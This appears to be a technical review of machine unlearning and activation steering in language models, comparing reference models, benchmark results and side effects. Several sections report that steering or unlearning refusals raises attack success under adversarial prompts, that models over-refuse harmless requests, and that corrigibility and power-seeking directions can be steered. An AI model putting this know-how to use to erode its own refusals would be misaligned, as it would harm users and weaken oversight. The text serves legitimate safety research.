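For a simple linear model with one deleted example, Dolgova and Stich derive how the damage depends on similarity. If x_f is the vector of features for the deleted example and x_q the vector for a retained one, gradient ascent adds an expected squared error of about

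```
c × (x_q · x_f)²
```

where c is the same for every retained example. With vectors of length one, a retained example with a similarity of 0.9 would suffer nine times as much extra error as one with a similarity of 0.3. This resembles the side effect of a ROME edit, which reaches other subjects in proportion to how much their keys resemble the edited one.

Dolgova and Stich attribute the damage to mismatched training targets. Suppose a company deletes half of its photos of couches. A model retrained without them still learns from the other half, so it will recognise many of the deleted couches and be less confident about others. Random labelling trains the model to label a deleted couch as a tractor or a tulip. The remaining couches share most of their features with the deleted ones, so this training also pushes the model towards mislabelling them.

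Further training on the retain set only partly repairs this. In their analysis of a simple classifier, it can make the model match a retrained one on every retained training example and still leave it wrong on new examples that resemble the deleted ones. This gives a theoretical reason to distrust a control made up of retained examples that were used in the further training.

The ideal target for a deleted photo would be the retrained model's prediction for it, but getting that prediction requires retraining. Dolgova and Stich approximate it with a "local teacher", a much smaller network trained only on the retained images most similar to the deleted ones. The teacher's predictions for the deleted images become soft labels, which spread probability over several classes (for example, mostly "couch" with some "chair"). The full model then trains on the retained images with their true labels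 and on the deleted images with the soft labels.

They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, after deleting half of the couch images. On the standard averages, the existing method closest to retraining was influence unlearning, which estimates how the deleted images affected the weights and reverses that effect. All figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

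| Images | Retrained | Influence unlearning | Local teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All retained images | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.4 |
| Retained couches | 99.7 | 74.6 | 97.4 |
| New couches | 49.6 | 32.0 | 43.0 |
| Deleted couches | 47.4 | 70.6 | 53.4 |

Influence unlearning lost 25 points on retained couches. Couches are such a small part of the data that this loss barely affects the average over all retained images, where the two methods look equally harmless. The local teacher's results are closer to those of retraining in all three couch rows. A teacher trained on random images protected the retained couches just as well (97.6%), so choosing similar images mainly helps with the deleted and new ones. The evidence for this repair comes from image classifiers and may not carry over to language models.

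A test set of near neighbours can still miss the damage if the model has been trained on those neighbours. In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026) deleted 5,000 random images from CIFAR-10, a simpler dataset with ten classes. For each deleted image, they found the most similar retained image of the same class, giving a "retain-similar" set of 4,575 images. They applied an existing method that resets the weights that matter most to the forget set and retrains those weights on the retain set.

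Compared with a retrained model, the method lost 0.49 points on the whole retain set but only 0.31 on the retain-similar images. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues suggest that these images are typical of their class and therefore easy to relearn. Surely it also helped that the second round of training included all of them. The method lost 2.58 points on new test images. The researchers' own method avoids resetting weights that also matter to the retain set, and its best version reduced the loss to 0.04 points on the retain-similar images and 0.64 on new ones. Near neighbours taken from the test images would have made a harder control.

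### Original or retrained model

The choice of reference model can greatly change the measured damage. That best version classified 85.3% of new images correctly, which is 0.6 points below the retrained model (85.9%) and 4.6 points below the original (89.9%). Part of the gap between the two reference models may be unrelated to the deleted data, because the retrained model went through its training images 35 times and the original 50 times.

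The two references disagree about particular kinds of case:

| Case | Compared with the original | Compared with the retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| The unlearned model loses a retained fact that retraining keeps | Damage | Damage |
| The unlearned model loses a retained fact that retraining also loses | Damage | No damage |
| The unlearned model keeps a retained fact that retraining loses | No damage | A mismatch |
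| The unlearned model fails a forget question that retraining gets right | Success | Too much forgetting |

The last case is common. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) gives examples from TOFU in which a model that never saw the forget set correctly answers questions about an author's gender and birthplace. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) finds that such a model answers a considerable portion of TOFU's forget questions, including some that would be hard to guess. A forget score of zero can therefore mean that the method removed more than the model had learned from the forget set.

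The retrained model seems the better reference for a request to delete data, because it is what the model would have been without that data. Users will care more about the comparison with the original model, since they lose the answer whatever the cause. Reporting both comparisons would be sensible. For hazardous knowledge, the retrained model may not be a suitable target, because an unlearned model that matched the retrained one would count as a success even if it could still work out the dangerous answer from other sources.

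Retraining a large language model without the facts to be removed takes far too much compute, so researchers usually teach a model some new facts by fine-tuning and then remove those. But Chew and colleagues found that such facts disappear much faster than ones from the model's original training. They also point out that fine-tuned facts can be removed perfectly by going back to the model from before fine-tuning. The better reference, a model that never learned the facts, is therefore available mainly in the cases where unlearning is easiest.

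Khan and colleagues warn against treating the retrained model as a gold standard. That model depends on one training recipe, and another run on the same retain set could give a different and equally valid model. Unlearning can also bring a model's accuracy scores closer to the retrained model's while moving its activations farther away. This happened in most of the 170 unlearned models that still did well on retained data. Compared with the original model, 132 had closer accuracy scores and 159 had more distant activations.

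### Facts that both sets contain

A retrained model is most useful when the forget and retain sets overlap. If a newspaper asks a company to remove an article about an earthquake, the model should lose the article's wording and any information found only there. It should retain the fact that the earthquake happened, because that is also on Wikipedia.

Jeung and colleagues built DUSK to test this. They invented 120 professors and wrote five documents about them in different styles. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, and each document also includes 12 who appear in no other. The task is to remove one document. The first three columns below show word overlap with the correct answers, and the last shows average accuracy on six general tests.

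| Model | Only in the removed document | Shared facts | Only in other documents | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Retrained | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| Gradient difference | 38.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 | 39.0 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |

The retrained model keeps nearly all the shared facts, so their loss is avoidable. None of the nine methods that Jeung and colleagues tested scored above 74.0 on them. All nine also fell further below the retrained model on shared facts than on facts that only the other documents contain, although for one method, RMU, the difference was small (24.3 points against 20.8). This is roughly what one would expect from the objective, because the removed document also states the shared facts. The first term therefore trains the model against them, while the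 second trains it to keep them.

The study's design partly determines the size of the losses. Jeung and colleagues stopped each run after the first pass through the data that left the score for facts in the other documents below 70, so every method was bound to show a loss there. The differences between columns are more informative than the absolute figures. Scores on general tests, the most distant control, fell by less than five points for every method.

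### Choosing the forget set

DUSK, like most benchmarks, supplies the forget set. A real request is more likely to name a song or a book, and someone then has to decide which text to train on. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) studied this step with 4,616 hit songs and 50 books. Each request named 50 works that the model could partly recite. A passage counted as recitable if the model, given 100 characters, assigned a probability of at least 0.001 to the exact next 100.

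They built some forget sets by searching large collections of training text for the requested works. As a stress test, they built another from the test passages themselves. The controls were all the other songs and books the model could recite. The table shows averages over three models for two unlearning methods, UNDIAL and SimNPO (a simplified form of NPO), using forget sets from one of the search methods.

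| Forget set | Method | Fall in recitable passages, requested works | Fall in recitable passages, other works | Change on general tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 |
| Keyword search | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 |
| Test passages | SimNPO | 100% | 84.9% | −5.1 |
| Test passages | UNDIAL | 100% | 84.1% | +0.1 |

Whenever a method removed nearly all of the requested text, it also removed about four fifths or more of the text that nobody had asked to remove. With SimNPO and keyword search, the other works lost more than the requested ones. The last row shows why a distant control isn't enough. General tests show no harm, although the models can no longer recite most of the other works. This is a failure of specificity, even if a company worried about copyright might be glad of it.

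Jha and colleagues suspect that the damage spreads because songs and books share text with one another and with the rest of the web. The lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up", for instance, appear in a restaurant review and a file of computer code. Alternatively, the models may have learned to stop reciting memorised text of any kind. A control intervention would help to distinguish these explanations, for example unlearning the same number of passages of ordinary prose that the models had never memorised.

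A forget set can also do harm if it includes facts the model doesn't know. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues added five facts per author that the model had never learned. After the same number of training steps, the model had forgotten the original five about as thoroughly as before (0.29 against 0.31). But the probability of a right answer about other authors was 0.41, compared with 0.66 without the extra facts. Because the model had never learned the added facts, training on them mostly disturbed the rest of what it knew.

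### Unlearning a refusal

Unlearning can target a behaviour instead of a fact. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) made two language models unlearn their refusals for one category of harmful request and then tested other categories. Refusals also fell in some of those, and how far the effect spread depended on the category unlearned. MMLU scores barely moved, but this is weak reassurance, partly because the researchers had chosen a version of each model whose score on some MMLU subjects had not dropped much.

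The spread resembled the distance effect for facts. Categories that the model represented more like the target before unlearning tended to lose more refusals, although two starting categories are too few to establish a rule. Adding examples of refusals from the other categories to the retain set recovered much, but not all, of the loss.

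## Steering a model to refuse fewer harmless requests

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, and many also refuse harmless ones that only sound dangerous. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering can reduce this over-refusal, but it should leave refusals of harmful requests unchanged. Those refusals are a very near control, because the target and the control are the same behaviour in response to different requests. There was already some reason to expect that steering would weaken them too, since the models that unlearned refusals for one category of harmful request also lost refusals in others.

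### Three levels of specificity

Goyal and Daumé divide specificity into three levels:

- General specificity means that the model keeps its fluency and its unrelated abilities. They measure it with perplexity, MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These are distant controls.
- Control specificity means that behaviour close to the target stays the same. Here that is the refusal of plain harmful requests.
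- Robust specificity means that the same nearby behaviour also survives a change in test conditions. Here they combined 100 harmful requests with 25 adversarial prompts, which gave 2,500 test cases.

They tested five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-2B). Four of the methods learn a direction from positive examples, in which the model answers harmless requests, and negative examples, in which it refuses harmless requests that sound harmful.

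| Method | How it finds the direction |
|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | Subtracts the average activations for the negative examples from those for the positive ones |
| Linear probe | Trains a classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart and uses its weights |
| Supervised steering vector | Adjusts the direction until the model is likely to produce the positive responses |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains for classification and for likely responses at the same time |
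| Partial orthogonalisation | Computes a "false refusal" direction, takes out some of its overlap with a "true refusal" direction, and removes the rest from the model's activations |

Partial orthogonalisation protects the near control by design. For the other methods, Goyal and Daumé made a variant that explicitly protects it by adding harmful requests paired with refusals to the positive examples. They also chose the steering strength and layer that gave the widest gap between compliance with harmless requests and with plain harmful ones. They therefore used the plain harmful requests, but not the adversarial prompts, to develop the intervention.

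### How the verdict changes with each control

These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B with difference-in-means steering and explicit protection. Safety is one minus the harmfulness score that a separate classifier gives the responses, and fluency is negative perplexity, so higher is better in every row.

| Measure | Unsteered | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmless requests that sound harmful | 0.84 | +0.08 |
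| The same, on a second dataset | 0.43 | +0.15 |
| MMLU | 0.55 | −0.07 |
| GSM8K | 0.45 | +0.05 |
| Fluency | −3.84 | −0.04 |
| Safety on plain harmful requests | 0.97 | −0.04 |
| Safety on harmful requests with adversarial prompts | 0.55 | −0.28 |

A researcher who measured only compliance would call this a success, and the distant controls don't change that conclusion much. The fall on MMLU was not statistically significant, although a test of 500 questions could easily miss a real loss of a few points. Plain harmful requests show a possible loss of 4 points against a gain of 8, which many people would accept. With adversarial prompts the loss is 28 points, three and a half times the gain on the first dataset, and the safety score falls by half.

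Safety under adversarial prompts fell in all 20 combinations of method and model, by between 0.05 and 0.30. Safety on plain harmful requests rose in nine of the 20. The supervised steering vector on Qwen reduced adversarial safety the least, but it also lowered the MMLU score by 29 points and raised compliance on the first dataset by only 4 points. Ranking the methods by robust specificity alone would make it look like the best one for Qwen.

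Explicit protection made little difference. Without it, difference-in-means steering on Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.03 on plain harmful requests and 0.28 under adversarial prompts, the same adversarial loss as with protection. As with practised retain questions in unlearning, protecting the training examples did not preserve the wider behaviour.

Part of the contrast between the 4-point and 28-point losses comes from the scale. An unsteered model that scores 0.97 refuses most plain harmful requests so firmly that moderate steering changes few of its answers. If we treat the scores as proportions, steering multiplied the odds of an unsafe response by about 2.4 on plain requests and 3.3 under adversarial prompts. These ratios are much closer than the point losses, so plain requests may have been too insensitive a control. But the scale can't be the whole explanation, because on Gemma all five methods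 raised safety on plain requests by 0.04 and lowered it under adversarial prompts by 0.10 to 0.16.

Goyal and Daumé offer an explanation based on the model's activations. In their two-dimensional plot, harmful requests with adversarial prompts lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. A direction that makes the model comply with harmless requests would then also affect harmful requests with adversarial prompts. The plot is suggestive, but two dimensions leave out most of what a layer represents. The experiment also lacks a control intervention, because it compares steered models only with unsteered ones. Perhaps any disturbance of the same size would weaken refusals under adversarial prompts, a possibility discussed in the section on random directions.

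The pattern also appears outside refusal. A second experiment steered models to rely on a passage in the prompt when it contradicted what the model had learned. With difference-in-means steering on Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the target rose from 0.35 to 0.52. Accuracy without any passage, the near control, barely changed (0.49 to 0.48). When the passage was on a related topic but irrelevant to the question, accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.25. This last result is debatable as collateral damage, because relying more on any passage is roughly the intended effect, applied too broadly.

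### Steering for unrelated traits

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* that steering can change refusal even when it targets something else. They steered six models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, towards traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, and measured attack success, the share of harmful requests that draw an unsafe response. Depending on the trait, attack success rose by as much as 57 percentage points or fell by as much as 50. The shifts were mostly below 15 points on plain harmful requests but often exceeded 30 under adversarial prompts, so testing only plain requests would again have understated the effect.

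The names of the traits poorly predicted whether steering made the models refuse more or less. Steering towards coordinating with other AI systems, for example, made them refuse more. The angle between the steering direction and the model's refusal direction was a better predictor. Li and colleagues computed the refusal direction from the difference between the model's average activations for harmful and harmless requests. Steering raised attack success when it pointed against the refusal direction and lowered it when the two aligned. In the adversarial condition with the clearest effect, this overlap explained at least 85% of the variation between traits in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest.

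In the Qwen models, steering towards self-awareness also had the unintended effect of making the model refuse fewer harmless requests, with the same loss of safety. Steering against LGBTQ rights made it refuse many more harmless requests.

*Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that steering directions learned only from benign examples, whether to make a model more compliant or to control its output format, also weaken refusal under adversarial prompts.

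Steering during training also has side effects. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) studied a method that adds the direction for an unwanted trait while a model trains on examples of that trait. This reduces the pressure on the weights to encode the trait, and the researchers remove the direction after training. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points across steering strengths. With hallucination as the trait and Qwen2.5-7B as the model, the intervention changed the control population far more than its target. Attack success on one benchmark fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, while measured hallucination fell only to 77.3%.

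This improvement may be partly an effect of the reference model, since training on the hallucination examples without steering seems to have damaged refusal. The steering may have prevented some of that damage. For sycophancy, the three safety benchmarks gave conflicting results. On Qwen2.5-14B, the share of unsafe responses stayed at 48% on one, the harmfulness score fell from 67% to 61% on another, and compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on the third. A researcher who used only one benchmark could have reported no effect, an improvement or damage, depending on the benchmark. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so some of the smaller differences could be noise.

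### Removing the component that weakens refusal

Overlap with the refusal direction may cause the trouble, but subtracting it reduced the average shift in attack success by only about 15–25% in the five larger models in Li and colleagues' experiments. Partial orthogonalisation rests on a similar idea, and in Goyal and Daumé's tests it still lost between 0.09 and 0.25 under adversarial prompts. A model may have several directions that contribute to refusal, and later layers can rebuild a removed component.

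Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, search for the harmful component instead of assuming that it is the known refusal direction. If v is the steering direction and r is a direction of length one, the repaired version is

```
v* = v − (r · v) r
```

which they then rescale to the length of v. They choose r by optimisation, with three goals. The steered model should be at least as likely as the unsteered one to refuse harmful requests, its behaviour on the target should stay close to that under the original steering, and it should not refuse more harmless requests. The method therefore builds two control populations into the repair.

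They tested it on directions for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or shutdown), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table shows attack success as a percentage, averaged over these behaviours and seven test conditions, one with plain requests and six with adversarial prompts.

| Intervention | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
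| Original direction | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Learned component removed | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

The repaired directions kept on average 105%, 88% and 113% of the intended effect on the three models. The table shows steering towards the behaviour, for which the Qwen2.5-14B figure was only about 75%. The repair also worked on three types of adversarial prompt that were not used in the optimisation. Explicit protection failed this kind of held-out test in Goyal and Daumé's experiment. False refusals of borderline harmless requests rose by at most 4.2 points compared with the original steering.

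Li and Kasneci conclude that the loss of safety can largely be separated from the intended effect. Their results support this as a practical claim, but the separation is incomplete. For one direction in Llama, a researcher who looked only at attack success would have preferred the version made without limits on false refusals and on changes to the target. That version brought attack success slightly below the unsteered level, but it also raised false refusals by 50 points and badly weakened the intended behaviour.

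On the two Qwen models, the repair also pushed attack success below that of the unsteered model, by nearly 9 points on Qwen2.5-7B. A safety team would welcome this, but a perfectly specific intervention would have left refusal of harmful requests unchanged. The optimisation rewards extra refusal, so it can choose a component whose removal leaves a direction that points towards refusal. Some of the measured success may therefore come from making the model safer than it was before steering, as well as from removing the damage steering caused.

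Averages also hide some remaining damage. The paper reports that attack success never ended more than 5 points above the unsteered level, but that figure is an average over the three behaviours. For corrigibility in Llama at the highest steering strength, attack success remained 12.5 points above the unsteered level in one adversarial condition. The original direction had raised it by 47.2 points, so the repair still removed most of the damage.

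Each steering direction needs its own repair, which took 90 to 120 minutes on one high-end processor. A shared repair worked less well. When the researchers averaged the components learned for the three behaviours and removed the result from a sycophancy direction, steering raised attack success on Qwen2.5-7B by 4.7 points instead of 10.6. A repair made specifically for that direction brought attack success below the unsteered level. The researchers tested models of up to 14 billion parameters and did not try the method on over-refusal steering, which is probably harder because the target and the near control are both refusals and may differ less.

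In *OPIUM*, Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026) come closer to that case by optimising a whole new direction, using one reference model for harmless requests and another for harmful ones. In one experiment, they started with a direction that made Qwen2.5-7B refuse more. It cut attack success from 32.5% to 14.1%, but it also cut full compliance with harmless requests that sound sensitive from 56.3% to 38.4%. The new direction was meant to act like the original on harmful requests and like no steering on harmless ones. With it, full compliance was 61.3% and attack success was 27.5%. Both scores were better than without steering, although most of the original direction's safety gain was lost.

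On Llama-3.1-8B, the original direction had lowered compliance by nearly 5 points, and the new direction recovered only 2 of them. Aravindan and colleagues measured attack success only on plain harmful requests. Most of Goyal and Daumé's interventions had also passed that control.

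## Steering one behaviour and measuring 66 others

The experiments on refusal used control populations that the researchers already had reason to worry about, so they could not reveal side effects nobody had thought to look for. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) drew up a fixed list of 67 behaviours, steered them one at a time and measured the effect on the other 66. The list covers general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety, with behaviours such as showing empathy, writing tests for code and refusing borderline requests.

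### Building the cross-effect matrix

The results form a cross-effect matrix, a table with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Ong and colleagues made one each for Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They computed each steering direction by difference-in-means, using about 50 pairs of prompts that encourage or discourage the behaviour. Some directions failed to change the behaviour they were made for, which left 52 steerable behaviours on each Gemma model and 47 on Qwen. The researchers still measured the other behaviours as possible side effects.

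They filled in each row as follows:

1. Find the widest range of steering strengths, from suppressing the behaviour to amplifying it, over which the model still writes coherent text.
2. Pick five evenly spaced strengths in that range. At each one, have the model answer 96 prompts four times. The prompts come in six sets of 16: ambiguous requests, coding, questions about a document, emotional support, creative writing and borderline harmful requests.
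3. Have another model, Gemma-4-31B, score every reply on all 67 behaviours. The scale runs from 1 to 4, except for three behaviours with a yes-or-no score.
4. For each prompt and each measured behaviour, fit a straight line to the scores as the strength increases, and record its slope.
5. Average the 96 slopes. Multiplying this average by the width of the range gives the total change in score.

Suppose the strengths are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the average empathy scores are 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. The slope is 0.1 and the width is 4, so the total change is 0.4 points.

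The six sets of prompts are necessary because a behaviour can only change on prompts where it could appear. For example, a model's replies to angry customers can't be used to measure how well it documents its code.

To decide whether an average slope differs from zero, Ong and colleagues compared it with how much the slopes vary between prompts:

```
t = average slope / (standard deviation of slopes / √96)
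```

Each matrix has more than 3,000 entries to test, so the usual 5% threshold would produce over 150 false alarms even if steering had no side effects. The analysis therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter threshold so that, on average, no more than about 5% of the entries called significant are false alarms.

### How common and how large the side effects are

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
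|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs tested | 3,432 | 3,432 | 3,102 |
| Significant side effects | 1,124 (33%) | 1,676 (49%) | 1,562 (50%) |
| Average per steered behaviour | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Median significant effect (points) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Smallest detectable effect (points) | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

The remaining pairs are not necessarily free of side effects, because the experiment would usually miss a change of less than about 0.1 points.

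The typical significant effect is modest. The table shows the change over the full range, from suppressing a behaviour to amplifying it, so steering in only one direction from the normal model would produce roughly half that change. But some effects are large. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised the score for initiative by 1.09 points over the full range.

Steering along random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This control covered just six entries of the matrix and used one random seed. The next section discusses why random directions look harmless here but not in other studies.

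Many of the side effects are versions of the same change. A single pattern explains about 64% of the variance in each matrix, and it runs from offering more suggestions, examples and background to giving short, minimal answers. Counting 33 side effects of one intervention therefore overstates how many separate things went wrong. Still, for about half of the significant effects, most of the change came from something other than this pattern. The same is true of most of the effect on safety behaviours in the two Gemma models.

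A judge that gave long answers higher marks for every behaviour could have produced this pattern by itself. Ong and colleagues tested this by scoring unsteered replies, where the strongest pattern explained only 9–10% of the variance. The pattern also remained in the steered results after they adjusted the scores for reply length. Steering itself seems to make models more or less expansive, whatever behaviour it is meant to change.

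### Side effects with opposite signs

Steering towards one behaviour can increase a second behaviour even though steering towards the second decreases the first. This happened in 18–26% of the pairs where both effects were significant (39, 95 and 53 pairs on the three models). On Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

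This is possible because the change that a steering direction makes to a reply can differ from the features that a judge looks for when scoring the behaviour. A thorough answer contains more claims, so it has more places for a caveat. An answer full of caveats may have less room for content. An invented example shows how the signs can come apart. Suppose that replies vary only in how much ground they cover and how much they hedge:

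| Behaviour | Steering towards it adds | Judge's score for it |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | 1 coverage, 0 hedging | coverage − hedging |
| Uncertainty disclosure | 0.6 coverage, 0.8 hedging | half of coverage + half of hedging |

Both directions work, raising the scores for their own behaviours by 1 and 0.7. Steering towards thoroughness also raises the uncertainty score by 0.5, but steering towards uncertainty disclosure lowers the thoroughness score by 0.2 (0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2).

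Researchers often try to predict side effects from the cosine similarity of two steering directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Here it is 0.6, whichever direction comes first. Any similarity measure is symmetric in this way, so it must get the sign wrong for at least one of two effects with opposite signs. The opposite signs in the real data also look reliable, since a separate test of each pair confirmed them for all 39 pairs on Gemma-3-4B, 89 of the 90 with enough data on Gemma-3-12B, and 46 of 53 on Qwen.

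Asymmetry cannot be the only reason that similarity predicts side effects badly, because at least 74% of the mutually significant pairs agreed in sign. Cosine similarity explained only 6%, 1% and 19% of the variation in side effects on behaviours held out from the fit, and the best of several adjusted versions reached 23%. The best version differed between models, so a researcher would have to measure the side effects first to know which one to use.

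Ong and colleagues also found no positive correlation between a direction's similarity to the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal. By contrast, Li and colleagues found that the same kind of overlap predicted attack success well in five of six models, but the two studies measured different things. Li and colleagues' clearest result came from adversarial prompts, whereas Ong and colleagues used non-adversarial prompts and had a judge score how strictly the model refused. Either way, low similarity to the refusal direction is poor evidence that steering is safe.

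### Forecasting side effects before steering

To allow for asymmetry, Ong and colleagues represent the steered behaviour and the measured behaviour differently. For the steered behaviour they use its steering direction, v. For the measured behaviour they train a linear probe, r, which estimates the judge's score from activations in a later layer. They also fit a matrix, W, that predicts activations in the later layer from those in the layer where steering takes place. The forecast is

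```
predicted side effect = (W v) · r
```

so W carries the steering direction forward through the model, and the probe estimates its effect on the score. Fitting W and the probes takes between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered replies, compared with about 128,000 steered replies for a full matrix.

The table shows the average rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects for a newly steered behaviour. It covers only the 37 to 46 measured behaviours for which the probes worked well.

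| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Cosine similarity, adjusted (whitened) | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the most similar behaviour already measured | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Estimated ceiling, given noise in the scores | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The forecast is better than similarity but far below the ceiling. With all 67 behaviours included, its score falls to between 0.22 and 0.30. Anyone who already has a matrix for their model would get a better forecast by copying the row of the most similar behaviour.

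The paper puts more weight on predicting signs. Among the tenth of cases with the largest predicted effects, the forecast got the sign right 68%, 78% and 71% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. But plain cosine similarity scored 66%, 75% and 67% on its own top tenth. On cases where both methods could make a prediction, the forecast led by 1 to 4 points, which could be due to chance. The forecast also works for behaviours that have no usable steering direction, which is a clearer advantage.

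The choice of measured behaviour explains 34–49% of the variation in the size of side effects, while the choice of steered behaviour explains 5–15%. Some behaviours change under almost any steering and others hardly change, so researchers have to check that their controls are about as easy to disturb as the target.

### Harmful and beneficial changes

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, used standard test sets in place of a long list of judged behaviours. They applied five steering methods to three models with three aims: to suppress refusal, to reduce hallucination and to reduce bias. They then measured what they call entanglement, the change on every test outside the area they were steering:

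```
entanglement = √( average of (score after steering − score before)² )
```

Squaring gives extra weight to large changes. If one of four test scores changes by 20 points and the others don't change, entanglement is 10 points, the same as if all four had changed by 10. Squaring also removes the sign, so an improvement counts as much as an equal loss.

Siu and colleagues split 990 measured deviations by sign and found 515 harmful, 343 beneficial and 132 zero. Harmful changes made up only 52% of the deviations but 84.3% of squared entanglement, because they tended to be larger. If every deviation had equal weight, these figures imply that a typical harmful change was nearly twice the size of a typical beneficial one.

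The table gives entanglement in percentage points for four of the control areas, with the harmful share in brackets.

| Control area | Suppressing refusal | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours, such as sycophancy | 12.9 (99%) | 4.2 (62%) | 3.7 (67%) |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 (92%) | 6.9 (90%) | 3.4 (93%) |
| Honesty and common misconceptions | 6.6 (30%) | 3.1 (61%) | 3.1 (76%) |
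| Reasoning | 0.9 (93%) | 1.1 (91%) | 0.8 (85%) |

Reasoning, probably the most distant control here, barely changed under any of the interventions. The researchers had screened out settings that changed the model's next-token predictions too much on ordinary instructions (an average KL divergence above 0.1). Without this filter, entanglement from steering refusal or hallucination often more than doubled. Interventions that passed the filter still changed social behaviours and moral judgement.

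The split by sign excludes political views because neither direction counts as better. Steering against hallucination also shifted political views, by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left depending on the model. A researcher who tested only one model could easily have mistaken its shift for a consistent side effect across models.

### Comparison with a written prompt

None of these results show whether activation steering is unusually imprecise, because any method of changing a model's behaviour may have side effects. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models. Most steer activations, but two use prompting and two use further training. The task was to make a model bring a given concept into its replies, for up to 500 concepts. They used eleven measures of side effects, including fluency, relevance to the request,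 knowledge, mathematics, bias and safety.

On neither model did any activation method express the concept more strongly than the better prompting method without a larger average side effect. In that method, another language model writes an instruction to include the concept, which goes in front of the user's request. Here are some of the results for English prompts on the smaller model, as scored by a judge from 0 to 2:

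| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA (a light form of fine-tuning) | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR (learned steering at every layer) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference-in-means steering | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

A-PSR had a considerably stronger effect than prompting, so someone who needs that might still choose it and accept the damage. Difference-in-means had less than a third of the prompt's effect and did more damage on both measures. Most of the evidence on side effects in this section and the previous one comes from difference-in-means or similar methods, so better steering methods may have a more favourable trade-off between effect and side effects.

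Some of the lost relevance is also hard to separate from the intended effect, because a reply about cooking that has to mention an unrelated concept will usually be less relevant to cooking. Yang and colleagues applied most methods at layer 20 of both models, which is about 77% of the way through the smaller model but 48% through the larger one. Some methods might have done better at another layer.

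The average lets gains on one measure cancel losses on another, unlike Siu and colleagues' formula. To test whether equal weighting had determined the result, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights for the eleven measures. In more than 99.8% of them, no other method beat the written prompt on both effect and side effects. When the weights fell mostly on a few measures, this figure dropped to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger. The result could therefore change for someone who cares about only one or two kinds of damage.

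### Model judges and fixed lists

Studies of this size depend on model judges because no human could score 128,000 replies on 67 behaviours. A second judge from a different model family agreed closely with Ong and colleagues' main judge on a subset of replies (a rank correlation of 0.93), but two judges can share the same mistake. To check the judge against human judgement, one of the researchers rated 20 replies for each of 15 behaviours, starting from ratings drafted by a language model. The judge reached the required correlation of 0.70 on only four of the 15 behaviours.

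Initiative and example-giving were not among those four, yet six of the nine strongest side effects on Gemma-3-4B are changes in one or the other. With one rater and 20 replies per behaviour, a low correlation doesn't prove that the judge was wrong, but human ratings so far provide little support for the largest numbers in the matrix.

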